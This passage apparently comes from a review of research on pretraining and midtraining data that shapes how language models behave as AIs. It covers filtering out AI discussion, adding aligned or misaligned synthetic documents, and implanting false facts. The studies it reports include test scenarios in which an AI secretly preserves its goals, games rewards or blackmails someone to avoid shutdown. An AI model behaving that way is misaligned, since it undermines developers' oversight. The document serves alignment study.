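Tice and colleagues compared adding and removing documents for one disposition, a language model's tendency to choose badly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They asked whether text about badly behaved AI systems causes this tendency. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

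One model trained on unfiltered text, and another trained on text from which a blocklist had removed nearly all discussion of AI, including technical terms, the names of AI companies, and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the team repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference.

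The other two models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents are news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes either the aligned action, which respects human oversight, or the misaligned one, and the document explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

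The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own goals. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents only for the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to other scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats.

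| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered from scratch | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points. Adding aligned documents reduced it by 36 points, even though all the text about dangerous AI stayed in the corpus. Doing both lowered it to 4%.

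The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its answers were the most affected by the position of the options. The score may therefore reflect weak preferences as much as a learned expectation that AI systems misbehave. The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices, but on a separate personality test it gave manipulative or callous answers more often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave, and that this pushed its answers towards chance.

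The aligned documents closely resembled the test, and less similar text was much less effective. The team tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and also new stories about a virtuous character. Both reduced misaligned choices less than the targeted documents did. The large effect on the textbook questions shows that the model learned more than answers to particular scenarios, but those questions still had the same format and dealt with similar dilemmas.

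### Adding the documents early or late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding aligned documents only during midtraining, or only in the billion-token continued run described in the first section. They then gave all the models the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often the post-trained models made misaligned choices on the article questions without a system prompt.

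| When the model trained on aligned documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The documents must account for most of the late run's effect on the base model. When the team used misaligned documents instead, with the same amount of replay and learning-rate schedule, misaligned choices rose to 73.5% rather than falling. Extra training or a higher learning rate alone could not have moved the two models in opposite directions.

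It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from timing. Synthetic documents made up half of the continued run but only about 1% of midtraining, so concentrating them may have mattered as much as putting them last. But the model that trained on them throughout had eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the midtraining-only model and still made slightly more misaligned choices, so the earlier documents evidently did little to strengthen the effect before post-training.

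Adding the documents throughout training may have made their advantage last longer. Post-training reduced the advantage over the unfiltered model from 35.5 points to 21.7 when the documents appeared throughout, from 43.8 to 19.7 after the continued run, and from 38.7 to 10.7 after midtraining alone. The continued run ended only two points behind adding the documents throughout, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a two-point difference could be chance.

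The misaligned documents had a different effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, 26.9% against 34.9%. Models trained on them only late still made more of these choices than the unfiltered model, at about 45%. Early exposure to bad examples may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away, as in the experiments with toxic text.

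Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four points, and the continued run lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues consider the overall loss minor. They list more serious limits on their conclusions: the models were small by current standards, the test used single questions with two options, and post-training included no reinforcement learning. Their safety examples for post-training also dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers.

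### The late filter that nobody tested

Every filtered model in the study, including those in the appendices, trained on filtered text from the beginning. Some then trained on aligned documents in midtraining or continued pretraining. No model trained on unfiltered text first and filtered text afterwards, so the study compares adding documents late with removing them early.

The missing run would take only about 36 H100 hours. An experimenter would continue training the unfiltered model on a billion tokens with no discussion of AI, using the same learning-rate schedule, and continue training a second copy on unfiltered text. If the gradient argument is right, the first copy's rate of misaligned choices should stay much closer to 45% than to 31%.

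Late filtering has reduced toxic writing, but there the remaining polite text taught the model an alternative. A corpus with no discussion of AI contains almost no examples of an AI choosing anything, so training on it does little to change how the model chooses when it acts as an AI. The result could differ if the filter removed only unfavourable portrayals of AI and kept the favourable ones. That would partly amount to adding favourable documents, because they would make up a larger share of what the model read about AI.

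Filtering also contributed little once a model had trained on aligned documents. After post-training, filtering from scratch lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 24.2% to 20.4% when the aligned documents were added in midtraining, and from 15.2% to 11.9% when they were added in continued pretraining. When they were included throughout training, filtering raised the rate from 13.2% to 15.6%. A developer who wants fewer misaligned choices therefore has little reason to imitate filtering. Tice and colleagues still think filtering is useful for some kinds of knowledge, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

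### Can false facts overwrite true ones?

If adding documents works well, a developer might remove a fact by adding documents that contradict it. Anthropic researchers tried this on a small scale in 2025 with synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model generate many documents written as if a chosen claim were true, then trained another model on them as ordinary text. They used the method mainly to change models' beliefs, but also demonstrated it as a form of unlearning.

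O'Brien and colleagues tried a larger version using the scientific papers on biological threats that they had used to define the topic they removed. They had a language model rewrite the papers in two ways. The weak version replaced advanced terms, numbers and the names of organisms with plausible errors that a non-expert would not notice. The strong version kept each paper's subject but filled the text with irrelevant school-level cell biology until it was close to nonsense. The team then mixed the false papers into the midtraining data.

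Training on the false papers did not clearly improve on filtering alone. It slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests it was more likely to raise scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, even though its facts were wrong.

This experiment doesn't show whether false documents can overwrite knowledge in an ordinary base model. It used filtered models, which had learned little about the topic and so had little to overwrite. A direct test would add the false documents to the unfiltered model's training and compare that model with the never-exposed one, using both the relearning test and exam questions.

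O'Brien and colleagues' second explanation matters more for such a test. They rewrote the papers one at a time, so the errors in different papers did not add up to a coherent alternative. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the true answer to a question a probability of 0.6, and that after training on false documents its predictions are weighted 90% towards the documents' false answers and 10% towards its old predictions. The true answer's probability falls to 0.06. If the documents used 100 different false answers equally often, each would have a probability of 0.009, so the true answer would still rank first. If they all used the same false answer, it would have a probability of 0.9 and the model would give it instead.

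Teaching a model consistent errors requires a separate set of documents for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) implanted one false fact in each of 25 models, using 10,000 documents per fact. At that rate, covering the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio would take nearly 13 million documents, close to the 15 million that Tice and colleagues generated. They paid about 500 dollars per billion tokens for some of their documents, so generating enough would be affordable. Listing every fact to overwrite would be harder, because the WMDP-Bio questions only sample the topic. Filtering doesn't require such a list, because a filter only has to identify each document's subject.

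Even a successful overwrite would suppress the true answer without removing it. In the example, the true answer keeps a tenth of its old probability, and training on a few true documents could restore the rest. The model would also give a wrong answer to a doctor or student with a legitimate question, whereas a model that never learned the fact might be uncertain.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

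A model could repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Believe It or Not* by checking whether models used an implanted claim in related tasks, such as estimates that depended on it through several steps, and whether the models defended it when challenged. They also used linear probes to compare the models' internal activity on implanted claims with their activity on facts they already knew.

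Beliefs taught through synthetic documents often passed these tests, while those taught through prompt instructions or direct edits to a few weights did not. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. *Believe It or Not* also reports that a Llama model recognised documents on many subjects as probably machine-written but still changed its beliefs. In the 2026 work on false facts in prompts, beliefs from synthetic documents withstood repeated challenges better than beliefs supplied through the prompt.

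The form of the text also affects how well models learn it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) taught models the contents of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Models recalled the contents better after training on documents than on the same material written as conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining and mainly learn how to use those facts from conversations.

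These results are encouraging for adding a new fact that fits with what the model has already learned. Overwriting hazardous science is closer to the fragile case, because a false claim about how a virus spreads would contradict other facts about viruses, many of them in general biology text that the filter keeps. Continued training on that text could then weaken the false claim and support the true one.

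An implanted belief can also fail to affect behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to convince a model that reward hacking (gaming the scoring system used in training) was compatible with being aligned. This was meant to let the model learn to cheat on tasks without becoming misaligned in other ways. The belief survived hostile questioning and debate but did not prevent the wider misalignment. An explicit instruction that presented the cheating as acceptable during training did prevent it.

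### Does the effect last?

Late documents might change only the model's first reaction to a question, and later training could easily reverse that. Some of Tice and colleagues' results count against this. They trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code, and the models made misaligned choices about as often as before. They found no sign of the drift back towards earlier behaviour that Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity would predict. But aligned documents gave no protection against harmful training data. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

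Reinforcement learning was a harder test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents. A second copy trained on misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions to teach them to reason, but no safety training.

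On the two-option test, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the third model. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent for the model, whichever action the AI takes in them. The run used no replay and only one type of document, so it is weak evidence against other kinds of added text.

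Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Training on these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Unlike the fiction in Tice and colleagues' experiment, these stories helped in scenarios they did not depict. The reason for this difference isn't clear, because the two studies used very different models and tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than giving examples alone.

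Added documents can also change what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had trained on first. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* applied a similar idea to Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, using documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, indicated by a marker in the text. According to Young, a co-author, this can limit how widely misaligned behaviour spreads during later training.

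In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues measured how much contrary training it takes to override added documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter and its world, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both policies gave the same answer. When the policies disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

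The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite the rules and said it preferred following them to making a profit. The reverse experiment, with documents that favoured profit, also weakened the learned policy, from 92% to 46%.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contrary examples. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a deliberately simple setting, and think AI companies may have better methods.

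In these experiments, later training reversed the model's choices far more easily than it erased its knowledge of the charter. A developer adding documents therefore has to make the behaviour last through later training. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now aims to start reinforcement learning from models whose aligned tendencies will persist through the rest of training. A developer trying to remove a topic instead has to erase knowledge that survives even when the behaviour changes.
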